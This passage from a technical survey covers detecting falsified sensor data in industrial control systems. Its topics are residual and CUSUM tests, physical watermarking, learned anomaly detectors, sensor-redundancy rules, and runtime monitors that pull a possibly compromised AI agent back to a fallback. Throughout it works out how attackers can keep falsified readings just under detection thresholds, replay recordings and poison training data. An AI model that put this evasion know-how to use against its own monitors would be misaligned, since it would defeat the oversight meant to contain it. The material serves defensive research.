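Training can also help a controller cope with false readings. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a drone controller to handle false positions and other corrupted sensor data. In a simulator, one network received the sensor values and details of the attack, such as a 5 m error in the satellite position, and learned to produce a reliable summary of the drone's condition for the controller. A second network then learned to produce the same summary from recent sensor readings alone, since a drone in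 flight has no record of the attack. Dash and colleagues report that the trained controller kept drones safer than conventional methods did, including under kinds of attack absent from training. They argue that limits on unsafe commands aren't enough, because a drone with a false position can move off course in a series of apparently safe steps.

If a controller is designed from recorded data, an attacker can also act earlier, by altering the recordings. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) shows that this can make the finished controller destabilise the real equipment, even if the attacker does not know how the designers will turn the data into a controller. The altered recordings remain consistent with a possible physical system, so they are difficult to detect. An attacker could finish tampering with the data for a learned tank controller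 before the controller took its first live reading, and a check of the live sensors would find them all accurate.

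## Detecting false readings with a model of the process

A monitor can check at every reading whether a tank's reported level agrees with its flow meters. It predicts the next reading from a model of the process, subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual, and applies a statistical test to the residual. If the result exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Designers choose the threshold to give a particular false-alarm rate, as *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) explains.

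### Predicting the next level reading

The simplest prediction for the tank starts from the last reading and adds the net flow of water since then:

predicted reading = last reading + (inflow − outflow) × 10 s / 10 m²

residual = actual reading − predicted reading

If the flow meters are exact and nobody is attacking, the residual contains only the noise in two level readings, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 m. The errors are independent, so their variances add, and the residual's standard deviation is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014 m.

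An attacker who suddenly lowers the reading by half a metre produces a residual of −0.5 m, about 35 times that deviation. As with any constant bias, only the first false reading produces a large residual, so the monitor has to keep the alarm on until someone has checked the sensor.

Many monitors predict from a running estimate of the level instead, and correct the estimate by only part of each residual. A Kalman filter calculates the correction that minimizes the average estimation error. If the tank's monitor corrects its estimate by a fifth of each residual, the estimate averages out much of the noise in past readings, and the residual's deviation falls to about 0.0105 m. After false readings suddenly drop by half a metre, the residual shrinks by a fifth with each reading and stays above three deviations for 13 readings, or about two minutes. By then the estimate has followed the false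 readings down, so the residual looks normal.

For processes with less convenient physics than a water tank, engineers can fit a model to recorded data, a method called system identification.

### Setting the threshold

The single-sample test looks at one residual at a time and raises an alarm if its size exceeds a threshold τ:

|r| > τ

With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, 0.27% of residuals are more than three standard deviations from zero. For the tank, three standard deviations is 0.042 m. The sensor gives 8,640 readings a day, so an alarm threshold of 0.042 m causes about 23 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations, or 0.057 m, reduces this to about one every two days.

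*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) recommends stating the expected time between false alarms instead of a percentage. A rate of 0.27% means one false alarm every 62 minutes, although the percentage sounds low. If someone attacked the tank once a year, the operators would get about 8,500 false alarms for each real attack.

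Real noise may not be Gaussian. Waves from the inlet or a loose connection can produce large errors more often than a bell curve would, and a threshold of four standard deviations would then cause more false alarms than the formula predicts. Urbina and colleagues measure the average time between false alarms by running the monitor on data without attacks and dividing the recording time by the number of alarms. This takes a long recording when alarms are rare. At one alarm every two days, a month of the tank's data would contain only about 16.

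### The chi-squared test and the cumulative sum

The chi-squared test combines the residuals from several sensors into one number:

z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r

Here *r* is the list of residuals, and the matrix Σ describes how much each residual normally varies and how they vary together. The monitor raises an alarm when *z* exceeds a threshold α. With one sensor, *z* is the squared residual divided by its variance, so α = 9 is the same test as a threshold of three standard deviations.

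With more sensors, the test can detect an attack that is too small to trigger an alarm on any single residual. Suppose the owner adds a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank, and the two residuals have independent noise. For two sensors, the threshold for a false-alarm rate *A* is −2 ln *A*, or 11.8 at the earlier rate of 0.27%. If both residuals are 2.5 standard deviations from zero, neither triggers its own three-deviation alarm, but *z* is 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5, which is above the threshold.

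The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over time. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, calculate it from the same *z*:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + zₖ − b)

The sum *S* starts at zero. When it passes a threshold τ, the monitor raises an alarm and resets the sum. At each reading the monitor subtracts a fixed amount *b* so that ordinary noise does not build up. Without an attack, *z* averages *m*, the number of sensors, and Murguia and Ruths prove that setting *b* above *m* keeps the sum from growing indefinitely. In their simulation with *b* slightly below *m*, the sum kept climbing even without an attack, so it would eventually have passed any threshold. Setting *b* far above *m* would hide small attacks.

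No exact formula gives the CUSUM threshold, τ, for a chosen false-alarm rate. Murguia and Ruths divide the range from zero to τ into small intervals and calculate the probability that the CUSUM value moves from each interval to each of the others at the next reading. They use these probabilities to calculate the average number of readings before a false alarm, then adjust τ until that average corresponds to the chosen rate. When they aimed for a rate of 2%, simulations gave 1.8% to 2.0%.

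### Finding a drift of one millimetre per reading

If an attacker lowers the reported level by a further 0.001 m at every reading, the average residual shifts by only a fourteenth of the residual's standard deviation. The single-sample test at 0.042 m would then produce about 24 alarms a day instead of 23, a difference no operator would notice.

The CUSUM above also misses this drift if the monitor predicts from the last reading. Squaring the residual removes its sign, so the test cannot use the errors' lean in one direction. The average of *z* rises only from 1 to 1.005, and even a *b* of 1.1 cancels the increase. If the monitor predicts from the slower running estimate instead, the estimate lags behind the drift. The average residual then grows to 5 mm, the average of *z* rises to about 1.22, and the sum starts to climb.

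A running water balance detects the drift more directly. The monitor stores one level reading and adds up the net inflow from then on. At every new reading, it compares this total with the change in the reported level. The difference equals the sum of the single-step residuals, with their signs. Each reading's noise enters one residual as a plus and the next as a minus, so only the noise in the first and last readings remains. The noise in the balance therefore has a standard deviation of 0.014 m however long the balance runs, while the drift adds a millimetre at every reading. After about 42 readings, or 7 minutes, the drift reaches the three-deviation threshold.

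| Threshold | Average time between false alarms (single-sample test) | Time for the running balance to find the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 deviations (0.042 m) | 62 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 4 deviations (0.057 m) | 44 hours | 9 minutes |
| 5 deviations (0.071 m) | about 200 days | 12 minutes |

Five deviations look like an easy choice here, since the owner gives up five minutes to eliminate almost all false alarms. The running balance causes about as many false alarms on average as the single-sample test, but they come in bunches because an unlucky first reading affects every later comparison. The monitor can reduce this problem by starting from the average of several readings.

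The table also assumes exact flow meters. If the inlet meter reads 1% too high at the usual flow of 0.02 m³/s, the balance gains an imaginary 0.072 m of water every hour, and the monitor raises a false alarm after 35 minutes. The monitor has to restart the balance periodically to clear such errors. Even with a restart every hour, the two meters must agree to within about 0.6% to avoid false alarms.

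If the balance restarts each hour from the latest reading, the monitor accepts whatever error that reading contains. An attacker who knows this can add just under 0.042 m of error an hour and hide a 0.8 m rise in about 19 hours, by which time the water has reached the float switch at 2.8 m. The extra water entering the tank is only about 0.6% of what customers draw, so the attack looks like a slight mismatch between the meters.

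These checks also require flow readings that have not been falsified. An attacker who adjusts a flow reading to match the false level, using the *a* = *Hc* method, leaves every residual in this section unchanged. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020) calls such an attack strictly stealthy. An attack that changes the residuals by less than some small bound, as the slow drift does, is only stealthy.

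### Measuring the damage an undetected attacker can do

Researchers usually judge a detector by the share of attacks it finds and its rate of false alarms. Urbina and colleagues show that these measures can be misleading, using the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a room-sized plant in Singapore that purifies real water in six stages. They attacked the stage where a pump doses the water with acid. Their monitor, which used a simple linear model and a CUSUM, had a perfect detection rate on false pH readings, false pump signals and several random attacks. The single-sample test missed the attack on the pump.

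They then assumed an attacker who knew the model, the test and the threshold, and chose each false reading so that it just avoided triggering an alarm. Against a more detailed linear model, this attacker needed less than three minutes to push the pH below 5, where the acid can damage filters, pipes and sensors. A nonlinear model that matched the process more closely delayed this to more than five minutes, but no model prevented it.

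If an attacker adapts to every threshold, every detector has a detection rate of zero, so an owner cannot use that rate to choose between detectors. Urbina and colleagues instead measure damage, as the largest deviation per unit of time that an attacker can cause without being detected. They plot this damage for each threshold against the expected time between false alarms. The better detector allows less damage at the same rate of false alarms.

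The type of test greatly affects this measure. Under a single-sample test, the attacker can make every reading differ from the prediction by the full threshold without raising an alarm. Urbina and colleagues use a CUSUM, which adds up the size of each residual minus a fixed allowance δ. Once the attacker has raised that sum to just below the threshold, each later reading can differ from the prediction by at most δ.

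The single-sample test would barely limit an attacker at the example tank. With the pump at full speed, the water rises 0.03 m between readings. If the attacker freezes the level reading, the residual is −0.03 m every time, which is within the 0.042 m threshold, so the tank fills without an alarm. The running balance passes the threshold at the second frozen reading. With its hourly restart, it limits the attacker to 0.042 m an hour. The single-sample test would allow 0.042 m every ten seconds, which is more than the pump can deliver.

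Urbina and colleagues ran a similar attack on one of SWaT's tanks. The controller closed the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so the attacker had to hide a 0.3 m rise in the water level to cause a spill. They tested 20 undetected attacks that lasted about 40 minutes each. With the single-sample test, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was low enough to cause frequent false alarms. The CUSUM test prevented a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

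That average is based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation. Eight or nine false alarms a day might also be too many for operators who have other tanks to watch. The attackers also had limited time, and a longer attack might have hidden more water.

The choice of model matters as much as the choice of test. Urbina and colleagues recorded traffic at a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers and simulated 10-minute attacks on the data. Many signals rose and fell together, and a model that predicted one signal from its own history and that of a related signal reduced how much an attacker could falsify readings undetected, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two. In a simulated power grid, models that included the commands sent to the equipment reduced the largest frequency error that could go undetected about tenfold compared with models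 that used only past readings.

The grid simulation also tested attacks on equipment instead of sensors. These were harder to hide because the attacker could not fully control the grid's response. A controller that corrected for accumulated error eventually brought the frequency back to normal after these attacks, but not when the sensor readings were false.

### When the damage has an upper limit

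Murguia and Ruths calculated how far a perfectly informed attacker could push a monitor's estimate from the truth without causing an alarm. The attacker sees the true readings, knows the monitor's prediction, and replaces each reading with the prediction plus the largest error that the monitor will not detect. The long-run limit on the estimate's error is proportional to √α under the chi-squared test and √*b* under the CUSUM, so the chi-squared limit is √(α/*b*) times the CUSUM limit.

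For two sensors and a false-alarm rate between 1% and 10%, α is between 4.6 and 9.2, and *b* can be just above 2. Murguia and Ruths describe the chi-squared limit as at least twice the CUSUM limit, but their formula gives 1.5 to 2.1 times. In their simulated chemical reactor, with a 2% false-alarm rate and a more cautious *b*, the CUSUM had a smaller advantage, with the chi-squared limit 1.28 times as large. The attacker must also know the current value of the sum, which the monitor never sends over the network.

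The limits apply only to processes that return to equilibrium on their own, as the reactor does. A tank stays at whatever level it reaches, so small hidden errors in its level keep adding up, and a detector can slow the attacker but not cap the total error. In the example tank, the attacker can bring the level to the float switch after 19 hours with an error that looks harmless in any single hour.

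### Looking for the echo of a secret signal

A replay attack gets past these tests. *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks* (2022) explains that when a process is steady, recorded readings have the same statistics as live ones, so the attacker needs no model of the plant. If the attacker at the tank replays the flow readings along with the level readings, the running balance stays near zero.

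Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed physical watermarking in 2009 and developed it further with Sean Weerakkody. This defence adds a small, secret random signal to the commands. The equipment responds to the signal, so live readings show its effects, while a replayed recording shows only the effects of an older signal, which do not match. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) describes the method as a way to find replays that ordinary detectors miss.

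Suppose the monitor secretly raises or lowers the tank pump's flow by 0.005 m³/s, choosing at random every 10 seconds. Each change should move the next level reading up or down by an extra 5 mm. The monitor cannot rely on the flow meters here, so it predicts the level from the pump command, leaving out the secret change. It then multiplies each residual by +1 if the secret change was an increase or −1 if it was a decrease, and averages the results. If demand is steady, the average is about 5 mm for live readings and near zero for replayed ones.

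The noise in one residual is almost three times as large as the echo, so the monitor must average many readings. The error in an average of *n* readings is 0.014/√*n* metres. After 72 readings, or 12 minutes, the error is a third of the echo, small enough to tell the two cases apart fairly reliably. But the tank can overflow in 333 seconds, less than half that time. To tell them apart before then, the monitor would have to change the flow by about 0.0074 m³/s, more than a third of the usual flow. With a smaller change of 0.001 m³/s, it would need five hours.

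The main drawback of watermarking is that a stronger signal, which exposes an attack sooner, also makes control less accurate and wears out pumps and valves. In *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018) look for the signal that best balances detection and control, and offer a procedure for approaching it when the designer does not know the system's parameters. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024), which derives its signal from the system's past state with a random delay, also judges designs by detection rate and lost performance.

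Watermarking is better suited to detecting slow sabotage than attacks that can cause damage within minutes, such as overflowing a tank. The 21-second recording that Stuxnet played at Natanz would have lacked the watermark's echo, but the attacker would also have controlled any detector running on the infected controllers. A monitor can also detect a short loop without a watermark, because the loop repeats the same noise exactly.

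A watermark does not expose every false reading. If an attacker subtracts half a metre from a live reading, the watermark's echo remains because the rest of the signal is real. An attacker who can read the commands and knows how the process responds can calculate the expected echo and add it to a false reading. Watermarking also requires more access than a passive monitor has because, as Al-Eryani notes, the monitor must control a channel to the actuators. At the tank, the monitor would need permission to change the pump's speed, which gives the owner another route to protect.

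Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues discuss a related approach, called a moving target, in which the defender changes the system's dynamics to reveal hidden attacks.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

Writing equations for a plant with dozens of interacting sensors takes a lot of work. Learned anomaly detectors train on recordings of normal operation instead. Some learn to predict the next readings from the last few minutes, while others learn to compress a set of readings and reconstruct it. The monitor treats the prediction or reconstruction error as a residual, and the owner sets the residual's threshold using normal data that the detector did not train on.

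The noise in a residual can identify a sensor. A study listed on CPS-VO, an online hub for research on cyber-physical systems, trained a classifier on patterns in this noise at SWaT and at WADI, a water distribution testbed. The classifier identified many of the sensors with an accuracy above 90%. It also detected attacks at SWaT designed to evade statistical tests.

This makes sense for attacks like the one Murguia and Ruths describe, where the attacker replaces the sensor's real noise with calculated values. But the real noise remains if the attacker adds a slow drift to live readings or replays a recording from the same sensor. The 90% figure is for recognising sensors and does not measure how many attacks the method would catch.

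Results for learned detectors depend heavily on how researchers count detections. Attacks in test data usually span many readings, and a common scoring rule called point adjustment counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough to alert an operator. However, the rule also gives the detector credit for alarms that occur during an attack but have nothing to do with it.

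With the adjustment, even a detector that flags 1% of readings at random can appear accurate. In a recording of 10,000 readings with four attacks of 300 readings each, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one reading in any given attack, which earns it credit for the whole attack. On average, it would get credit for about 1,141 of the 1,200 attack readings (95%) and flag about 88 normal readings, so 93% of its alarms would appear correct. Without the adjustment, it finds 1% of the attack readings, and only 12% of its alarms are correct. A fairer comparison would include such a random detector and report the detection delay and the time between false alarms.

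The test data can also make a detector look better than it is. If the training and test recordings come from the same few days, the test can't show how the detector will respond to new but harmless conditions. A detector trained on winter data from the example tank might raise false alarms all summer, when customers use more water. The choice of test attacks matters just as much, because the linear model at SWaT seemed perfect until Urbina and colleagues designed an attack to evade it.

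### A learned detector for mobile networks

In mobile networks, software can steer traffic and switch cells off based on performance reports from base stations. In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to find false reports before the control software used them. An emulated network with 50 devices and three base stations ran for three hours and produced one record per device each second. Each record included data rates, packet counts and the device's share of radio capacity.

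To simulate attacks, Alimohammadi and colleagues chose devices and periods at random. They described each device's normal values with a bell curve, multiplied its mean and spread by 1.2 to 1.5, and replaced the real values with random draws from the new curve. The detector, an LSTM (a type of neural network for sequences), found between 62% and 99% of the false data. It found more when the changes were larger or when it could examine a longer sequence of records. Alimohammadi and colleagues point out that an attacker could use smaller changes to avoid detection, but would probably do less harm.

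The detector had learned from labelled examples of this same kind of attack, so the results show how well it recognised a familiar pattern. Randomly drawn values also break the usual sequence of readings, which may have made them easier to spot than a slow drift. The three-hour emulation cannot show how often the detector would raise false alarms on a live network. With 50 devices reporting every second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 1,800 harmless records an hour.

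The detector takes 40 to 50 milliseconds to process its input. Control loops take 10 to 1,000 milliseconds, so this is fast enough for the slower ones, but the fastest would finish several cycles before the result arrived. Alimohammadi and colleagues consider the delay well within the limits for the whole range. At one record per second, each extra record in the input sequence also adds a second of waiting.

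A learned detector is only as trustworthy as the data it receives. *Closing the Visibility Gap* (2025) points out that several detectors for mobile networks are designed on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the telemetry before it reaches them. Al-Eryani argues that when an attacker controls enough channels, a safe network and an unsafe one can produce identical readings, in which case no amount of training data will help a detector tell them apart.

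## How many independent measurements a monitor needs

When false readings match what a different state would produce, a monitor can find the true state only from measurements the attacker has not falsified. The number it needs depends on how many channels the attacker controls and whether the owner knows in advance which channels those could be.

### Three level sensors

Suppose the tank has three level sensors, which read 1.99, 2.00 and 2.01 m, and the monitor uses the median. If an attacker falsifies one reading, the median stays between the two accurate ones, whatever value the attacker picks. If the attacker subtracts half a metre from two of the readings, the median falls by about half a metre, and a PLC that used it would fill the tank to about 2.5 m.

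In 2008, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320, which measure the angle of the oncoming air, failed together near Perpignan, France, without any attacker. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, French investigators found that workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors, and that water entered at least two of them and froze in flight. Code7700, an aviation website, quotes the finding that two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, normal values for cruising flight, and that the crew did not notice. Australian Aviation's *Pilot error, frozen sensors behind Air NZ A320 crash* reports that the aircraft's protection systems therefore could not respond when the pilots tested them at low speed, and the crew lost control. The investigators also blamed the low altitude of the test and the crew's lack of training for it. Even so, a median of the three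 sensors would have followed the two frozen ones.

### The rule for any number of sensors

A system is observable if its readings over time, together with the commands sent to it, fit only one state. The tank is not observable from its flow meters alone, because the same flows can occur at levels of 1.0 m and 2.5 m. Adding a level sensor makes it observable.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) considers an attacker who can write any values to *q* of a system's sensors. It proves that, without noise, a monitor can recover the system's state if and only if the system stays observable no matter which 2*q* sensors are removed. The monitor may know *q*, but not which sensors the attacker controls.

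The number doubles because an attacker who controls *q* sensors can make two different states look the same if removing some 2*q* sensors leaves the system unobservable. In that case, two states, A and B, produce the same readings on all the remaining sensors. The attacker splits the 2*q* sensors into two halves, and makes the first half read as it would in B if the true state is A, or the second half read as it would in A if the true state is B. Either way, the first half fits B and the second half fits A, so the monitor receives the same data. For example, if two level sensors read 2.0 m and 2.5 m, either one could be false.

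The rule is also sufficient. Suppose the data have two possible explanations, each with at most *q* inaccurate sensors. Then at most 2*q* sensors are inaccurate in either explanation, and all the others are accurate in both. If those others are enough to determine the state, it must be the same in both explanations.

It follows that a monitor can never correct for false readings on half or more of its sensors. Detecting that something is wrong takes less redundancy. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, note that the system only has to stay observable after the removal of any *q* sensors. For identical level sensors, this gives:

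| Level sensors | False sensors the monitor can correct for | False sensors it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |

The sensors don't have to measure the same quantity. Fawzi and colleagues showed that almost all linear systems reach the maximum in the middle column, because each part of the state eventually affects every sensor. The tank is an exception. Only one of its three meters reads differently at a level of 2.0 m than at 2.5 m, so the tank cannot tolerate even one false sensor.

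The plant's own controller can sometimes make up for missing sensors. Suppose the PLC reads the level over a private wire, while the monitor receives its readings over the plant network. If the PLC pumps in an extra 0.001 m³/s for each centimetre the level is low, the inflow also indicates the level. A false report to the monitor that the water is 10 cm low would then conflict with an inlet meter showing no extra flow. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, if the controller can drive the system to any state, a suitable local response maximizes the number of attacked sensors the monitor can correct for and leaves the designer almost free to choose how quickly the system settles.

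To recover the state, the monitor looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data. The number of sets to check grows very quickly with the number of sensors, so Fawzi and colleagues also studied a faster method, which picks the state that disagrees least, in total, with the readings. When identical level sensors are each read once, at the same moment, that state is the median reading. In general, the faster method needs a stricter condition than the 2*q* rule.

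### Measuring only what matters for safety

A runtime monitor only has to tell whether the system is close to a dangerous limit, which is easier than recovering the whole state. Al-Eryani applied the 2*q* rule to this task in a single-author preprint, with proofs for a simplified linear model and tests in simulation.

In the basic result, the monitor lets the AI run until the system leaves its normal range, then switches to the fallback. Without noise, this monitor can guarantee safety against *q* false channels if and only if the system meets the 2*q* condition. The "only if" part assumes that a compromised AI can push the system into the state that the readings hide. In simulated networks with too few actuators, a compromised AI sometimes could not do this.

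Al-Eryani then relaxed the condition to cover only the quantity that defines safety. If two states fit the same readings and are equally close to the limit, the monitor doesn't have to tell them apart. At the tank, uncertainty about the water's temperature would not affect a monitor that guards against overflow.

How much this helps depends on how safety is defined. In a simulated network of six mobile-phone cells, a monitor that had to protect every cell tolerated one false channel. It tolerated two when safety concerned a single cell, three when it concerned the total load, but only one when it concerned any of three alternate cells. Across 32 simulated networks, defining safety by total load raised the number of false channels tolerated in 78% of cases, but never in networks laid out as a one-way chain.

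Tan and colleagues had earlier reached a similar condition for choosing safe commands. In their simulation, a vehicle had eight sensors, two each for its position and speed along each of two axes, and an attacker falsified three. The readings were consistent with four possible states. The controller allowed only commands that were safe in all four, and the vehicle stayed within its limits. Tan and colleagues warn that the search for possible states may be too slow for large systems. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems, where bounded disturbances turn each possible state into a small region.

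### Why a better detector cannot help

No detector can distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one that produces identical readings, because it receives the same input in both. Even a detector that makes random choices will raise the alarm equally often in the two states.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft preprint, extend this to readings that are similar but not identical. They consider a command that is safe in one state and unsafe in another, and prove that:

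α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the highest acceptable chance of approving an unsafe command, and β is the chance of blocking this particular command when it is safe. The distance δ runs from 0, when the two states produce identical readings, to 1, when their readings never overlap. If δ is 0 and the owner accepts an α of 1%, the monitor must block the safe command at least 99% of the time. With the same α, a δ of 0.3 lowers that minimum to 69%.

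Suppose the tank has two level sensors, reading 2.0 m and 2.6 m, and the agent asks to raise the water by 0.3 m. This is safe if the first sensor is right, but if the second is right, the water will reach the float switch. Wan and colleagues describe three ways to stay safe without finding out which is true:

- **Rule out a state that the system could not have reached.** If an operator measured 2.0 m by hand 100 seconds ago, the level can't be 2.6 m now, because the pump adds at most 0.5 m in that time even if customers draw nothing.
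- **Allow only commands that are safe in every remaining state.** Matching the pump's flow to demand holds the water at either level, provided that the flow readings are accurate.
- **Switch to the fallback** if no such command exists.

### Adding channels the attacker cannot write

The 2*q* rule assumes that any sensor could be false, but the owner often knows which sensors an attacker could falsify. In Al-Eryani's six-cell network, an attacker might falsify the six channels based on phone reports, one per cell, but not the base stations' own traffic counters. The table shows how many false channels a monitor can tolerate with and without this knowledge.

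| Trusted counters | Any channel may be false | Only the six phone-based channels may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

Three trusted counters determine the state on their own, so the monitor can ignore every other channel and tolerate false data on all six phone-based channels at once. Load that one cell sheds moves to its neighbours, so the counters in a few cells eventually reveal the load in all of them. With only two trusted counters, the monitor still has to rely partly on the phones' reports.

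The position of the counters matters as much as their number. Two counters in neighbouring cells tolerated two false channels, while two on opposite sides of the ring tolerated only one. Load can vary around a six-cell ring like a wave, and such a wave can be zero in two opposite cells, so counters there would miss it. No such wave is zero in two neighbouring cells. Al-Eryani's search for the best positions also found placements where two counters were enough to determine the state, so the jump at three in the table is partly due to where those counters were placed. He warns against using neighbouring positions as a general rule, since another layout could reverse the result.

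### Acting on the worst possible state

If the attacker controls more channels than the system tolerates, the monitor can't determine which of several possible states the system is in. Al-Eryani tested this in the network with two trusted counters by giving the attacker two channels, one more than the monitor could tolerate. The compromised AI pushed the load into a pattern that showed up on only four channels, and the attacker falsified two of them so that the readings also fitted a normal state. Al-Eryani ran the same attack against five monitors, without noise, on a scale where a load of 1 is the safety limit.

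| Monitor | Highest load | Switch to the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a possible state that the attacker chose | 52.9 | Never |
| Finds the best overall fit to all readings | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Switches when the possible states disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Acts on the worst possible state | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| Acts on the worst possible state, without correcting for delay | 18.5 | Step 18 |

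The monitor that accepted the attacker's choice let the load pass the limit at step 16, by which time its estimate was 65 times too low. The monitor that acted on the worst possible state kept the load at or below 58% of the limit. It is safe because the true state is always one of the possible states, so it can't be worse than the worst of them. This monitor also let the AI run eight steps longer than the monitor that switched at the first disagreement.

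The last row shows the effect of old data. A monitor that needs several readings to work out the state gets the state as it was at the earliest reading, so it has to calculate how far the system could have moved since then. If the tank's monitor used three readings, its estimate would be 20 seconds old, and the water would have risen another 6 cm at full pump speed.

The best-fit monitor also stayed within the limit, but this is weak evidence for it because the attack was not designed against it. All five results come from a single attack, and the attacker had a perfect model of the network. When Al-Eryani added a 1% error to the attacker's model, the false readings revealed the attack in 92% of trials. With a 0.5% error, they revealed it in 76%. Such errors would give a defender of the tank little protection, because the tank's model is so simple.

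If a monitor acts on the worst possible state, an attacker can force the switch to the fallback at any time by pushing the system as far as the monitor's trigger. At a tank with two level sensors, false readings from one would be enough. If that sensor reported 2.75 m, a monitor guarding against overflow would have to treat the level as real and take control away from the agent. The attacker could no longer cause an overflow this way, but could keep the agent out of use for as long as the false readings lasted. A fallback that stopped the pump would also let the tank run empty.

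Good measurements also cannot make up for a weak fallback. In another of Al-Eryani's simulations, the attacker added real traffic to one cell and falsified nothing. The monitor correctly switched to the fallback every time. The fallback kept the network safe when the attacker added two sessions per period, but not five.

### How much noise the monitor can tolerate

Noise adds to the number of possible states, because a monitor cannot reject a state whose predicted readings are only slightly off. To keep the AI running during normal operation, the trigger has to be far enough from the normal range to allow for this. Al-Eryani's condition is:

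margin ≥ 2*v* / (trigger − normal limit)

The normal limit is the edge of the range in which the AI should be free to run, and *v* is the largest total noise expected in one set of readings. The margin is how strongly a change in the safety-relevant quantity affects the remaining readings after removing the 2*q* channels whose loss weakens that effect most.

In one simulated case, the margin was 0.913, the normal limit 0.20 and the trigger 0.30. With *v* at 0.03, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.6, so the system meets the condition. With *v* at 0.1, it is 2.0, so the system fails the condition and the monitor would sometimes switch to the fallback when nothing was wrong. Failing the condition makes the AI less available, but it does not make the worst-state monitor unsafe, because the true state is still among the possible ones.

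One of the tank's three level sensors may give false readings. Removing any two sensors leaves one accurate reading and a margin of 1. If the noise stays within 0.03 m, the trigger must be at least 0.06 m above the normal limit. Gaussian noise occasionally exceeds any fixed bound, so the safety guarantee fails as often as that happens.

An owner who fits a model to recorded data should check the margin, not only whether the system is observable. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 simulated samples, with an error of about 0.14%. The yes-or-no observability test then gave a tolerance of three false channels, when the true number was one, while the margin changed by only about 1%. The test was wrong because the small errors had broken the network's exact symmetry, so a hidden pattern left a trace in the model that was too faint to measure in practice.

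The same approach can handle channels that an attacker can influence but not fully control, by treating their possible error as extra noise. If the tank's maintenance form limited sensor corrections to 0.1 m, a single false test record could raise the setpoint to at most 2.1 m, instead of 2.7 m.

### Monitors that read only the agents' messages

Some proposals for mobile networks have AI agents check one another. Each agent receives a trust score based on how well its reports match what the others expect. Al-Eryani shows that a monitor that reads only these reports cannot tolerate even one corrupted channel, because it has no measurement outside the attacker's reach.

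He tested such a score with five agents that read overlapping sets of channels. When one agent's report was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. During the attack on the measurements, every agent reasoned correctly from the data it received, so their reports stayed consistent. No score fell below 0.48, even though the load passed the safety limit at step 16 and reached 35 times that limit. A second language model that checked the tank agent's reasoning against the same maintenance notes would have the same weakness.

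### Choosing sensors for the tank

With one break-in to the plant network, an attacker can falsify the readings from the tank's level sensor and both flow meters. Four possible additions would help the monitor, some much more than others.

| Addition | What it tells the monitor after such a break-in |
|---|---|
| Two more level sensors on the plant network | Nothing, because the attacker can falsify those too |
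| Separately wired flow meters on the inlet and outlet | How fast the level is changing, but not the level itself |
| A separately wired float switch near the bottom | Whether the tank is almost empty |
| A separately wired pressure gauge at the bottom | The level |

The pressure gauge adds the most. It determines the level on its own, so it works even if every reading on the plant network is false, just as three trusted counters are enough when all six phone-based channels are false. It can detect both overflow and an empty tank, and it shows a rise long before the water reaches the float switch at 2.8 m. It would also expose the contractor's false test record, because a level sensor that really read 0.7 m too high would disagree with the gauge. For this to work, someone other than that contractor has to calibrate the gauge.

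A low float switch is a cheaper option if the owner can't install a gauge. Together with the existing switch at 2.8 m, it would detect when the water reaches either dangerous limit, which is all the safety condition strictly requires. But a switch gives no warning until the water reaches it, so it leaves less time to respond than a gauge would.

If every channel is open to attack, the monitor has to compare several, and the 2*q* rule should then count routes of attack instead of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues point out that an attack on a sensor may really be an attack on its communication link. The median of three level sensors survives one false reading, but if two of them share the plant network and the third has its own wire, one break-in on the network falsifies two readings and the median follows them. To survive one break-in, a monitor that takes the median needs three sensors on three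 separate networks, whereas a single gauge that the attacker cannot reach is enough by itself.

Sensors can share weaknesses other than a network, as on the A320, where one careless rinse disabled two of them. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that drawing the AI, the monitor and the fallback as separate boxes does not make them independent. The owner also has to check for shared sensors, power supplies, processors and communication links. For example, an installer might save cable by connecting the new pressure gauge to the tank's PLC, which would then pass the gauge's readings to the monitor. An attacker who took over the PLC could falsify those readings along with everything else it sends.

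## Checking the AI's commands and behaviour before they take effect

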